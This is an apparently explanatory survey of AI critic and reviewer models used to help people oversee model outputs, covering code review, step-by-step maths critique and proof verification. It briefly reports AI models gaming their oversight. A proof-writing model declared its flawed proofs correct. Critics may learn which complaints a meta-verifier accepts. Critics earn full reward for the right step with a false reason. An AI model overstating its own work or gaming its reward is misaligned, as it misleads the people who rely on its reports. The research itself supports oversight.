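For example, the critic wrote eight critiques of the earlier summary of coronavirus measures in Los Angeles, and the labeler accepted six. Four of those six are about irrelevant material, so they count as one flaw here. The other two concern a claim about a Navy ship and the wording of the first sentence, so there are three flaws in total. The table shows what happens if the evaluator sees only the critiques with the highest helpfulness scores.

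| Critiques shown | Correct | Precision | Flaws pointed out | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2 | 2 | 100% | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| Top 4 | 4 | 100% | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| Top 6 | 5 | 83% | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| All 8 | 6 | 75% | 3 of 3 | 100% |

The third and fourth critiques are correct but only repeat the first. The third flaw appears only in the critique with the lowest score, so the evaluator has to read two wrong critiques to reach it. That critique only suggests rephrasing a sentence, so many evaluators wouldn't mind missing it.

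The recall figures overstate recall because they count only flaws that the critic mentioned at least once. If the summary left out something important that neither the critic nor the labeler noticed, the true recall is lower. Measuring recall properly requires flaws known in advance, such as the bugs that contractors inserted for CriticGPT.

### Four filters

Saunders and colleagues describe four steps that decide what reaches the evaluator.

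The first uses the critiqueability score to decide whether to ask for a critique at all. The threshold is hard to set because answers with low scores can still have real flaws. In one published sample, the model answers only that a strange story is about a world with an eighth day. The answer has a critiqueability score of 0.364, but the critic suggested mentioning that not everyone lives in all eight days. That critique scored 0.790 for helpfulness, and the labeler accepted it.

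A developer could instead write a critique of every answer and use the critiques' scores to decide which answers people should review. McAleese and colleagues tried this on ChatGPT training data, using their reward model to score the critiques. Prioritizing answers whose critiques scored highly raised the chance of catching a problem and lowered the rate of hallucinated flaws. This takes more computation because the critic has to run on every answer.

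The second step is sampling at several temperatures to get varied critiques. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of each token is. At temperature 1, the model samples from its own probabilities. At 0.5, it squares them and rescales, so a token that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. At 0, it always takes the most likely token, so eight samples would all be the same critique. In the main experiment with labelers, Saunders and colleagues drew one critique at each of the temperatures 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 1. For the published samples, they drew all eight critiques of an answer at a single temperature, which may be one reason those samples are so repetitive.

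The third step removes duplicates, but it seems to have caught only exact copies, since two critiques of the word "principals" that differed by a full stop both stayed in the list. Merging critiques by meaning would shorten the list further, though the program would have to keep the most specific version.

Finally, the helpfulness score determines the order of the remaining critiques. Labelers saw the ranked list with the scores beside it and could click a button to adopt a critique, then edit it.

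Saunders and colleagues tested the ranking by using critiques to choose between two answers to the same question. A person judged how severe a problem each answer's critique described, and the answer with the milder problem was chosen. The choices were better when the person saw the highest-scoring of eight critiques than when they saw one unselected critique, and better still when they saw all eight. So the score helps identify good critiques, but showing only the top one leaves out useful information.

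Ranking remains a weak point in more recent systems. For Go code, *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026) reports that models can list a broad range of plausible issues, but that the priorities they assign don't reliably match those of human reviewers. It advises developers to use the list but not trust the order. It also found that filtering candidate comments with the help of the code revisions they would lead to was effective.

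### Four critiques or eight

Early in the 2022 project, Saunders and colleagues compared unassisted labelers with labelers who saw four or eight critiques.

| Assistance | Critiques found per answer | Minutes per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 ± 0.05 | 6.27 ± 0.31 |
| 4 critiques | 1.06 ± 0.07 | 5.82 ± 0.27 |
| 8 critiques | 1.31 ± 0.08 | 6.26 ± 0.27 |

The first four critiques raised the number of flaws people found by 0.32, and the next four raised it by another 0.25, so the benefit had barely begun to level off. People took no longer with eight critiques than with none. Four critiques may have saved them about half a minute, but that difference is roughly the size of the noise. The experiment didn't test more than eight critiques, so it doesn't show where the benefit ends.

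Reading eight critiques took labelers no extra time, which is a little surprising. This may be because they spend most of their time on the flaws they record. In the main experiment, each additional critique a labeler found was associated with about one more minute of work, and assistance made no difference to the time once Saunders and colleagues controlled for the number of critiques found.

The summaries were short, though, and most critiques were single sentences that a labeler could check against one passage. The count also includes every critique a labeler wrote down, even wrong or trivial ones. A later section covers how false critiques affect people's judgments.

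### Force Sampling Beam Search

A CriticGPT critique contains several comments, so its developers had to control how many. Because the critic tends to leave problems out, McAleese and colleagues added a search procedure, Force Sampling Beam Search, that runs after training. It makes the critic keep writing when it would otherwise have stopped, and uses the reward model to filter out padding.

The procedure works as follows:

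1. Add the marker that opens a quotation to the empty critique, so that the critic has to begin by quoting some part of the answer. Sample 4 continuations.
2. Score each one with the reward model and keep the best 2.
3. Delete the token that ends each of these critiques, along with the last paragraph if it contains no quotation (for example, a closing remark that the issues need fixing). Add the quotation marker again, which forces another comment, and sample 4 continuations of each.
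4. Repeat the selection and continuation until there have been 4 rounds of sampling.
5. Collect the critiques from all the rounds and choose the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward-model score}+\lambda\times\text{number of quotations}$$

The first round produces 4 candidates. Each of the other three rounds extends 2 critiques in 4 ways, which gives 8. The total is

$$4\times[2\times(4-1)+1]=4\times[2\times 3+1]=28$$

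The short critiques from the first round stay in the pool, so the search can still return one if every extra comment was bad.

The bonus $\lambda$ is the drop in the reward-model score that a developer will tolerate for one more comment. Suppose the search finds three good candidates (the scores are invented):

| Candidate | Reward-model score | Total, λ = 0 | Total, λ = 0.15 | Total, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
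| 2 comments | 1.0 | **1.0** | 1.30 | 1.6 |
| 3 comments | 0.9 | 0.9 | **1.35** | 1.8 |
| 5 comments | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.15 | **1.9** |

With no bonus, the shortest critique ranks first. A bonus of 0.15 per comment is enough to offset the third comment, which lowered the score by 0.1, but not the next two, which lowered it by 0.25 each. A bonus of 0.3 per comment offsets all three.

McAleese and colleagues set the bonus at four levels, chosen to match the 10th, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the critique lengths found in the search. CriticGPT's critiques averaged 2, 3, 4 and 5 quotations at these levels, and the standard version uses the third. On natural bugs, a larger bonus made the critiques more comprehensive but also added spurious claims. A developer can therefore adjust this balance without training a new critic.

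The search didn't make up for a weaker critic. With the same reward model and search, ChatGPT's critiques became longer and more comprehensive, with 4 to 7 quotations on average, but they were never as precise as CriticGPT's.

McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting is best for helping people label training data, the job they built the critic for. To find out, they would have to collect a full set of labels at each setting, train a model on each set and compare the models, which they judged too expensive.

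### OpenAI's deployed code reviewer

A developer who finds an automatic reviewer annoying can just ignore it. Trębacz and colleagues therefore accepted somewhat lower recall for OpenAI's code reviewer in exchange for comments that people trust. They want each comment to have a high value of

$$pS-V-(1-p)F$$

where $p$ is the chance that the comment is correct, $S$ is the harm avoided by fixing a real problem, $V$ is the effort of checking the comment, and $F$ is the damage done by a false alarm. Suppose a bug would cost 120 minutes later, checking the comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20 (again, invented figures). The comment is worth posting if its chance of being correct is above $(10+20)/(120+20)$, or about 21%. If the comment is about a typo that would cost 5 minutes, it isn't worth posting even if it is certainly correct. Trębacz and colleagues make the same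 point about typos in a personal research notebook.

This formula doesn't always favor precision, since it would justify a comment that is probably wrong if the bug it describes would be catastrophic. But checking a comment on real code can take a long time, which pushes the reviewer toward precision. In a talk about the project, Trębacz said she first thought a comment on her own code was wrong and learned that it was right only after an hour's work. The experienced engineers OpenAI hired to evaluate the comments also found them hard to judge, because they didn't maintain the code.

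OpenAI makes the opposite choice during training. An automated check that scores a model's code as it learns should catch as many mistakes as possible, and Trębacz and colleagues don't mind if it is oversensitive, since no person has to read its comments. They therefore treat checking code during training and reviewing it for people as separate tasks. Labelers who use CriticGPT fall somewhere in between, because they are paid to read every comment but can still be misled.

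Instructions control how this reviewer trades off finding more problems against raising fewer false alarms, as the length bonus did for CriticGPT. GPT-5 finds many real problems and raises many false alarms when told to report everything, and fewer of both when told to report only serious bugs it is sure about. Earlier reviewers usually saw only the diff, which lists the changed lines, and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. When Trębacz and colleagues let GPT-5 look through the repository (the project's whole code base) and run the code, it caught more critical issues and also raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for code review helped further.

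More context doesn't always help. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) reports that every model it tested did worse when given file contents along with the diff. The two results may be compatible, since a reviewer that can search a repository takes only what it needs, while a model given whole files in its prompt has to sort through them. The models also differed, and those in *SWE-PRBench* included the older GPT-4o.

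Some of the missing context isn't in the code. In *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, Srikanth (2026) describes renaming an internal notification, a one-line change that compiles but breaks other programs that listen for the old name. Teams can now give OpenAI's reviewer written rules about cases like this. In OpenAI's tests, reviewers with the rules reported 98% of the violations they were supposed to find, compared with 58.3% without them. Srikanth gives no equivalent figure for false alarms but warns that broad rules easily create noise.

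The deployed reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that OpenAI's coding agent wrote entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments lead to a code change, compared with 53% on code written by people. Trębacz and colleagues interpret this as the reviewer being similarly effective on both. The gap could also be an early sign of a problem they are watching for, because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code.

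These percentages only approximate precision. An author may skip a correct comment about something minor, or make a harmless change in response to an incorrect one because it is easier than arguing. The percentages also don't measure recall, since authors can't react to comments the reviewer didn't write.

### Checking comments before anyone sees them

Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a system in which several agents each look for a different kind of issue, and a verification step then tests their findings against how the code actually behaves. The system removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and attaches them to the relevant lines. The number of comments isn't fixed. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports an average of 7.5 findings on Anthropic's own changes of over 1,000 lines and 0.5 on those under 50 lines. Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of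 findings as incorrect, but that figure leaves out any bad findings they didn't bother to mark.

Independent tests show much worse results. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenCodeReview*, tested reviewers on 200 real pull requests with 1,505 expert-verified comments. Their own system includes a filter that can only delete comments. The filter sees only the diff, not the rest of the repository, and deletes a comment only if the diff directly contradicts it. It keeps comments that depend on code elsewhere, because the reviewer may have seen evidence that the filter can't.

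| Model | Reviewer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.6-Opus | Claude Code | 7.2% | 28.9% |
| Claude-4.6-Opus | OpenCodeReview | 33.9% | 20.0% |
| Claude-4.8-Opus | Claude Code | 15.9% | 12.7% |
| Claude-4.8-Opus | OpenCodeReview | 37.8% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 27.8% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenCodeReview | 32.1% | 15.5% |

The same model can have very different precision and recall depending on the system around it. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote few comments and missed about 95% of the known issues, which fits OpenAI's stated preference for precision. The OpenCodeReview team was testing its own product, which also differs from the others in its tools and in how it divides up files, so the filter may explain only part of its good results. All the precision figures are probably too low, since a correct comment counts as wrong if the issue it raises isn't among the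 1,505 known ones.

A filter can remove only the false comments it recognizes, and models are poor at recognizing them. *CRJudgeBench* (2026) asked models to judge 359 review comments, 130 of which were untrustworthy, and the models tended to accept them. In its best reported result, the benchmark's own trained judge, Sentinel, caught 37.69% of the untrustworthy comments, or 49 of them. Its other scores imply that it wrongly rejected only about 3 of the 229 sound ones. Using it as a filter would therefore lose almost no recall, but it would raise precision only from 64% to about 74% and leave the evaluator with 81 plausible comments that are wrong.

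## Critiquing mathematical and other step-by-step reasoning

A critic can naturally comment on the individual steps of a mathematical solution, as code reviewers comment on lines of code. A developer or a program splits the solution into numbered steps, and the critic reads them in order, identifies the first wrong one and explains the error. The evaluator then has one step and one explanation to check. If the critic finds no wrong step, it approves the solution.

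Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, give a typical case. The problem asks for the whole number *n* between 0 and 180 for which cos *n*° = cos 568°. The first four steps of a small model's solution come to this:

1. Cosine repeats every 360°.
2. 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
3. Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and therefore cos 208° = cos(−28°).
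4. Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.

This leads to *n* = 28. Steps 1 and 2 are right. Step 3 correctly starts from the symmetry of cosine about 180°, but that symmetry means cos θ = cos(360° − θ). The formula in step 3 gives the wrong sign, since cos 208° is about −0.88 and cos(−28°) is about +0.88. Step 4 then applies a true rule to a wrong value. With the right formula, cos 208° = cos 152°, so the answer is 152.

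QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model from 2024, critiqued this solution. It tested the formula from step 3 at 30°, found that cos 30° and cos 150° have opposite signs, and identified step 3 as the first error. An evaluator with a calculator can repeat that test in seconds without knowing how to solve the problem.

Two careful annotators could disagree about step 4, because the deduction is valid but the value is wrong. Zheng and colleagues avoid this disagreement by asking only for the earliest error. In *LLM Critics Help Catch Bugs in Mathematics*, Gao, Cai and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 sort a mathematics model's wrong steps by cause. Errors carried over from an earlier step, like the one in step 4, were the largest group in both school and competition problems.

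### ProcessBench

The ProcessBench test set contains 3,400 solutions from twelve versions of open models. The problems come from four existing collections: GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (both up to olympiad level).

Finding the first error was hard for people too. Zheng and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics, but they hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so the team gave them reference solutions. Three experts checked each solution. If they disagreed, the team added up to two more until three gave the same result. The team discarded the roughly 30% of solutions for which three experts never agreed. Among the remaining flawed Omni-MATH solutions, the first three experts had agreed on the first wrong step only 47.8% of the time.

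The annotations also show that a right final answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. Among solutions with a right final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Training that rewards only the final answer would reinforce these flawed solutions.

Let $a_w$ be the share of flawed solutions for which the model names exactly the right step, and $a_c$ the share of correct solutions that it approves. The score is their harmonic mean:

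$$F_1=\frac{2\,a_w\,a_c}{a_w+a_c}$$

A critic that approves everything gets $a_c = 100\%$ and $a_w = 0$, so it scores 0. One that finds the first error in half of the incorrect solutions and approves 90% of the correct ones scores about 64.

The table shows some of the scores from December 2024. A process reward model gives each step a number or a verdict without giving reasons. The other models are general language models prompted to critique the solution step by step.

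| Model | Type | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Process reward model, human labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Prompted | 36.5 | 36.6 | 29.7 | 27.4 | 32.6 |
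| GPT-4o | Prompted | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Prompted | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | Prompted | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The larger prompted models beat most of the process reward models, even without training for this task. Small prompted models did badly, with Llama-3.1-8B averaging 5.1. Prompted models can reason at length before giving a verdict, which probably explains part of the lead of QwQ and o1-mini.

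Zheng and colleagues attribute the poor results of the weak process reward models to the labels they were trained on. Math-Shepherd and similar methods label a step by having a language model continue from it many times and counting how often it reaches the right final answer. The label therefore depends on which model writes the continuations, and a model can reach the right answer even after a wrong step. The team trained its own process reward model on PRM800K, an earlier collection of human step labels, and it did far better on the hard problems than others of the same size.

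Researchers still report ProcessBench scores in 2026, and step labels still matter. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a comparison in which a model with additional large-scale step supervision had the best overall result and a model trained on machine-made labels scored very low. Critics trained for this kind of task in 2025 scored below o1-mini. The best version of DeepCritic, a 7-billion-parameter critic, averages about 66 over the four parts, compared with 87.9 for o1-mini. A current frontier model would probably beat 87.9, but later papers have often changed the scoring rules, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the 2024 table.

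Low scores for finding the first wrong step need to be compared with the scores that guessing would get. Errors cluster in the early steps, and *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) estimates that a guess based on position alone finds the first wrong step in 19% to 23% of flawed solutions. Two small prompted models, with 7 and 24 billion parameters, found it in about 50% of flawed solutions on GSM8K. On Omni-MATH they found it in 32% to 33%, which is about ten points better than the guess.

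Critics are now also given this task for agents that use tools, where each step is an action. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests whether 20 models label each step as human annotators did and whether they find the first wrong one. It counts a run without errors as a success if the critic approves it, and scores those runs together with the flawed ones. A critic that approves everything therefore gets some credit, whereas it would get none under ProcessBench's harmonic mean. *GPRM* (2026) describes another test for agents, in which the critic must also identify which module of the agent caused the error.

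### Training on explanations and second looks

Step labels mark which steps are wrong, and an obvious addition is an explanation of why. Gao and colleagues first had GPT-4 judge steps and explain its verdicts. The verdicts were correct for 85.1% of steps on school problems but only 59.7% on competition problems, which was too unreliable for training data. So the researchers gave GPT-4 the correct label for each step and asked only for the explanation. Graduate students then reviewed the results.

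Gao and colleagues trained their model, Math-Minos, on 30,000 of these explanations and then on yes/no labels. It outputs only a score, so the explanations help during training but evaluators never read them. When the model was used to pick the best of 256 solutions to each problem, accuracy was 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points higher than with the same kind of model trained without the explanations. The competition test has 500 problems, so one point there is five problems.

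In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the written critique as the output. They noticed that prompted critics mostly repeat the solution's own calculation and then approve it. To get deeper critiques, they had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct critique solutions from PRM800K one step at a time. The model then wrote a second critique that either checked the step by a different method or looked for mistakes in the first critique. They kept a solution only if the second-round verdicts matched the human labels on every step, and they merged the two critiques of each step into one.

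The second critique made a difference mainly on wrong steps. In the data kept for training, the first critique had misjudged 565 of 4,100 wrong steps (14%) but only 3% of the correct ones. A critic trained on this data sees examples of mistaken first verdicts being corrected.

Training on about 4,500 merged critiques raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 34.1 to 54.1 across six test sets, including the four parts of ProcessBench. Yang and colleagues then added reinforcement learning on 40,700 examples with human labels. The critic received a reward of 1 if its final judgment (the number of the first wrong step, or "no error") was right and 0 otherwise. This raised the average to 67.1, compared with 58.2 for GPT-4o.

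They also tried replacing the human labels with 14,200 machine-made ones. Like Math-Shepherd, they had a model continue from each step, but they applied a stricter rule. They labeled a step as the first error only if every continuation from it and from each later step failed, while more than half of the continuations from each earlier step succeeded. They discarded wrong solutions without such a step. The average with these labels was 63.5, which looks much better than the other results for machine-made labels. However, this critic had started from the 4,500 critiques that agreed with human labels, so the result still depended partly on human labeling.

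Yang and colleagues also used the critic to help other models correct themselves. On 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy rose from 77.0% to 82.0% when it revised the solutions that the trained critic had rejected. With the untrained 7-billion-parameter model as critic, accuracy fell to 76.2%. A reasoning model of the same size as the trained critic raised accuracy more, to 83.4%, but it often did not stop at the first error as instructed and went on to solve the problem, so Qwen2.5-72B could copy its answer.

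### Training data without human critiques

Human labels for individual steps become scarce as problems get harder. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces SCRIT, a method in which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct writes its own training data. The model often approved wrong solutions when asked to critique them directly. The team therefore first showed it a correct solution to the same problem and had it list the key ideas and likely pitfalls, then had it check the solution under review step by step.

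Each critique ends with a corrected solution. The model then checks the correction without the reference, and the team discards the critique if the model finds an error. This removes critiques that approve every intermediate step and then call the last one wrong, apparently because the answer differs from the reference.

The 665,000 solutions yielded 342,000 critiques that passed. The pass rate was 91.8% for GSM8K problems but 27.1% for olympiad problems, so the method produces the least data where critics are weakest. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the same model to imitate 170,000 of the passing critiques, half of them about correct solutions, without a reward at this stage. They left out the reference solutions so that the critic would learn to work without them. Under stricter rules than those of ProcessBench, the model's average score on PRM800K and ProcessBench rose from 37.8 to 45.0,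 compared with 58.9 for o1-mini.

The SCRIT team compared its method with a version of CriticGPT's in which the model, instead of contractors, inserted the errors. The model's errors were simple and repetitive, mostly arithmetic slips or confused variables, and training on more of this data made the critic worse at guiding corrections. SCRIT depends more on outside supervision than its name suggests. It needs a correct answer for each problem, and the team took these answers from another model's solutions. When people checked 100 of the answers, about 85% were correct.

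Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Think-Critique*, trained one model to solve problems and critique its solutions at the same time. After each step, the model writes a short justification and marks the step 1 if it is correct or 0 if it is not. GPT-5 wrote the first critiques, for solutions by a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They discarded solutions where GPT-5's verdict on the final answer disagreed with that of an answer-checking program, which left 5,056 examples.

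Imitating these critiques produced a model that approved nearly everything. The reinforcement learning stage used separate rewards for a correct final answer, for following the format, and for the critique. The critique reward was 1 if the model judged its own final answer correctly and 0 otherwise. The intermediate steps had no labels, so Xu and colleagues relied on the model's final verdict to improve its verdicts on earlier steps. They applied the critique reward only to the critique tokens, so that the model wouldn't change its solution just to make the verdict easier.

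Adding the critique reward to reinforcement learning raised the share of wrong steps that the model flagged from 31.6% to 57.3%, but lowered the share of correct steps that it approved from 93.9% to 85.1%. About 19% of all steps were wrong, so in 1,000 steps the model would flag about 109 of the 190 wrong ones and about 121 of the 810 correct ones. More than half of its complaints would be false, compared with a little under half without the reward. The solutions averaged around 250 very short steps, so each would get roughly 30 false complaints, enough that an evaluator would soon stop reading them.

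Another weakness of these figures is that the test's step labels came from GPT-5-mini. The tested model was also too small to follow ProcessBench's output format, so nobody can compare it directly with the other critics there. Xu and colleagues found that the model solved problems equally well with its critiques switched off (48.5% right) and on (48.4%). Its training improved its problem-solving, but writing the critiques did not help it recover from mistakes along the way.

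Critiques did help when a model used them to choose its next step. In *Dancing with Critiques* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a model proposed five candidate steps, critiqued each one in words, and picked one after reading the critiques, without any special training. On GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, a 70-billion-parameter model got 54.5% right this way, against 51.5% when it chose without critiques, a gain of six questions. An 8-billion-parameter model got 38.9% with its own critiques but only 32.3% with critiques from the larger model, which fits the earlier evidence that a better critic doesn't always lead to a better result.

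### The wrong step and the wrong reason

Matching a human's step number is an imperfect test of a critic because the location of the first error may be debatable, as the experts' disagreements over ProcessBench suggest. Tang and colleagues describe a probability problem in which the annotator marked step 2 as the error, though the solution had already counted the combinations wrongly in step 1. In another solution, step 3 identifies a pattern in a series of remainders and step 4 applies it, and either could count as the mistake. They accept an answer within one step of the human label.

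This tolerance is generous for short solutions. In a five-step solution, a critic that always names step 3 would count as right for an error at step 2, 3 or 4. The tolerance only makes sense together with some check on what the critic says about the step.

This check is necessary because a critic can pick the right step for the wrong reason. In one example from Tang and colleagues, the critic correctly rejected step 2 of a problem about handshakes, but its corrected solution gave 22 handshakes when the right answer was 12. They therefore count a critique as right only if it also leads to a correct solution. With their two changes, o1-mini's average score on ProcessBench falls from 87.9 to 65, and its score on Omni-MATH falls from 82.4 to 38.6. Tang and colleagues ran o1-mini themselves, so differences in the setup may explain some of the drop. But the tolerance should have raised the score,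 so much of the original 87.9 may come from critiques that identified the right step but did not lead to a correct solution.

The example Yang and colleagues use to illustrate DeepCritic has the same problem. The question asks for the smallest perfect square that is the sum of four consecutive positive even integers. The solution calls the first integer *x*, so the sum is 4*x* + 12 = *y*², and step 2 concludes that *y* − 2 and *y* + 2 must both be divisible by 4. An untrained model approves this step. DeepCritic rejects it, matching the paper's label, on the grounds that *y* only has to be even.

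But DeepCritic's argument overlooks the condition that *x* is even. If *y* = 4, then *x* = 1, which the problem rules out. In the smallest solution, 6 + 8 + 10 + 12 = 36, *y* is 6, so *y* − 2 = 4 and *y* + 2 = 8 are both divisible by 4. The claim in step 2 holds for every valid solution, but the step doesn't justify it because it never uses the fact that *x* is even. A good critique would have asked for that justification. DeepCritic instead called a true statement false, and it would still have received the full training reward of 1, because the reward depends only on the step number.

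Few benchmarks would catch this. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) describes one in which the model gives an explanation and a correction along with the step, but the paper's evaluation uses only the step number. That is enough to evaluate a model that outputs scores, but not a critic whose readers act on its explanations.

### Proofs, which have no final answer

For many proofs, there is no final answer that a program could check, so a reward like the one in *Stepwise Think-Critique* has nothing to work with. The judgment has to come from reading the argument. *DeepSeekMath-V2* starts with mathematicians who score model-written proofs: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for sound logic with small errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal error or gap. A critic, which the paper calls a verifier, lists the problems it finds in a proof and predicts the score. Its reward for a predicted score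 $s'$ when the experts gave $s$ is

$$R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|$$

Suppose a proof skips one easy case and the experts give it 0.5. One critique points out the missing case and predicts 0.5. Another objects to a correct line and also predicts 0.5. Both get a reward of 1, so training doesn't favor the critique that found the real flaw.

To fix this, a second model, the meta-verifier, is given the problem, the proof and the critique, and judges whether the listed issues exist and whether they justify the score. It was trained on critiques that experts had graded on the same scale of 0, 0.5 and 1. The critic's reward is the product of the score reward, the meta-verifier's grade and a format check. In the example, the first critique would still earn 1, while the second would earn 0 if the meta-verifier detected the false complaint.

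With this reward, the average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the critic predicted the experts' scores as accurately as before. However, the meta-verifier graded the critiques' quality, so some of the gain may come from the critic learning which complaints the meta-verifier accepts.

The DeepSeek team also used the two models to label new proofs automatically. The critic analyzes a proof several times, and for each analysis that reports a problem, the meta-verifier votes on whether the problem is real. If the votes confirm enough of the analyses with the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If they confirm none of the reported problems, the proof gets a perfect score of 1. The team discards unclear cases or sends them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely, and the team reports that its labels agreed well with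 expert judgments. However, if every analysis misses a flaw, the flawed proof enters the training data with a perfect score.

The proof-writing model needed separate training to judge its own work. Without it, the model tended to declare its proofs correct even when the critic easily found flaws. During training, its proof counted for 76% of the reward and its analysis of that proof for 24%, so it got more reward for reporting an error than for hiding it. To solve contest problems, it revised its proofs until one passed all 64 checks or it ran out of attempts. Mathematicians judged that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. For problems it didn't fully solve, it usually identified the real gaps in its proof, which helps readers decide what to trust.

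Tests on other proofs show how often critics still miss such gaps. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. They abandoned the first-error rule because the first mistake in a long proof is often a slip in notation, while the fatal one comes later. Instead, experts read each proof in full and marked its errors as either fatal or recoverable, meaning that a small correction would fix them.

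The table shows the share of valid proofs a model accepted and the share of invalid ones it rejected. The fourth column counts a rejection only if the model's explanation agreed with the experts' analysis. The last column is the harmonic mean under this stricter rule.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reason | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% | 65.1 |
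| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 64.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 51.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% | 47.9 |

Requiring a rejection to give the right reason lowered the share of invalid proofs counted as rejected by an average of 12.3 points across the eleven models tested. The models also differ in ways the last column doesn't show. When GPT-5.5 rejected an invalid proof, its reason was right about 75% of the time, but it also rejected a fifth of the valid proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 missed most of the invalid proofs, but about 92% of its correct rejections had the right reason, and it rarely objected to a valid proof. GPT-5.5 would suit someone who wants to know whether a proof might be wrong, while someone with little time for false complaints might prefer Opus. Kong and colleagues chose proofs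 on which a model's repeated verdicts disagreed, so all the critics would probably do better on a random sample.

The weakest critic in the table, gpt-oss-120b, caught few errors by itself, but it was reliable at judging whether each explanation matched the experts' analysis. People who checked these judgments agreed with 96.7% of them. This is further evidence that checking an explanation of an error is easier than finding the error, but only when the checker has an expert's analysis to compare with.

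Kong and colleagues trained a critic on about 2,000 expert annotations. They added about 1,200 repaired proofs because a critic that learned mostly from flawed proofs would reject too many proofs. Its reward depended on how well it agreed with the experts' analysis, so a correct verdict with a wrong reason received a lower reward. On a separate test set, the system scored 82.1 for its verdicts alone, substantially better than GPT-5.5.

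This system accepts a proof only if eight separate checks all approve it. As a made-up example, suppose the checks are independent, and each misses a fatal error half the time and wrongly rejects a valid proof 5% of the time. All eight would miss the error 0.4% of the time, but at least one would reject a valid proof 34% of the time. Real checks make some of the same mistakes, so both effects are probably smaller.

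Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, measured the trade-off between precision and recall with three inexpensive open models that graded 1,000 proofs as pass or fail. Requiring all three models to pass a proof gave the highest precision, and human graders had also passed 85.5% of the proofs accepted this way. Requiring only a majority gave the highest recall, accepting 91.2% of the proofs that human graders had passed. On a sample of 200 proofs, two of the three models agreed with the human decisions about as well as much more expensive models did. But all the models were given a correct proof and a marking scheme, which a critic of new mathematics would not have.

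Even with a marking scheme, graders have to decide how much a proof can leave out. *QEDBENCH* (2026) applies two sets of standards to the same university-level proofs. One follows the textbook definitions of a particular course, and the other lets a proof skip steps that a specialist would find trivial. So a complaint about a skipped step can be right under one standard and a nitpick under the other. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), two experts separately graded 48 solutions from 0 to 7, using the official marking scheme and a reference solution, then discussed their disagreements to settle on a single grade.

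## Critiquing summaries, essays, stories and papers

Disputes about a summary or story are more open-ended than disputes about a proof, which either establishes its theorem or doesn't. Most flaws in a summary or story are omissions, misplaced emphasis, or a style that some readers dislike. Two careful evaluators can agree that a critique is true and still disagree about whether it counts against the answer.

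Reviewers of scientific papers deal with both kinds of question at once. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, 2026) took ten criteria from thirteen sets of review guidelines and sorted them by how much reliable evidence reviewers have when they decide.

| Evidence at review time | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Relatively reliable | Completeness of reporting |
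| Limited | Technical correctness, adequacy of methods, coverage of earlier literature, reproducibility, ethics |
| None that is reliable | Novelty, importance, fit with the venue, clarity |

A complaint from the top row, such as a missing sample size, is easy to check. A complaint that a paper isn't novel depends on which earlier work the reviewer knows and how big an advance they expect. Clarity is also in the bottom row because a paper that is clear to a specialist may not be clear to anyone else. Nobody can give a critic the right answers for the bottom-row criteria, so it has to learn from people's opinions.

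### Omissions in summaries

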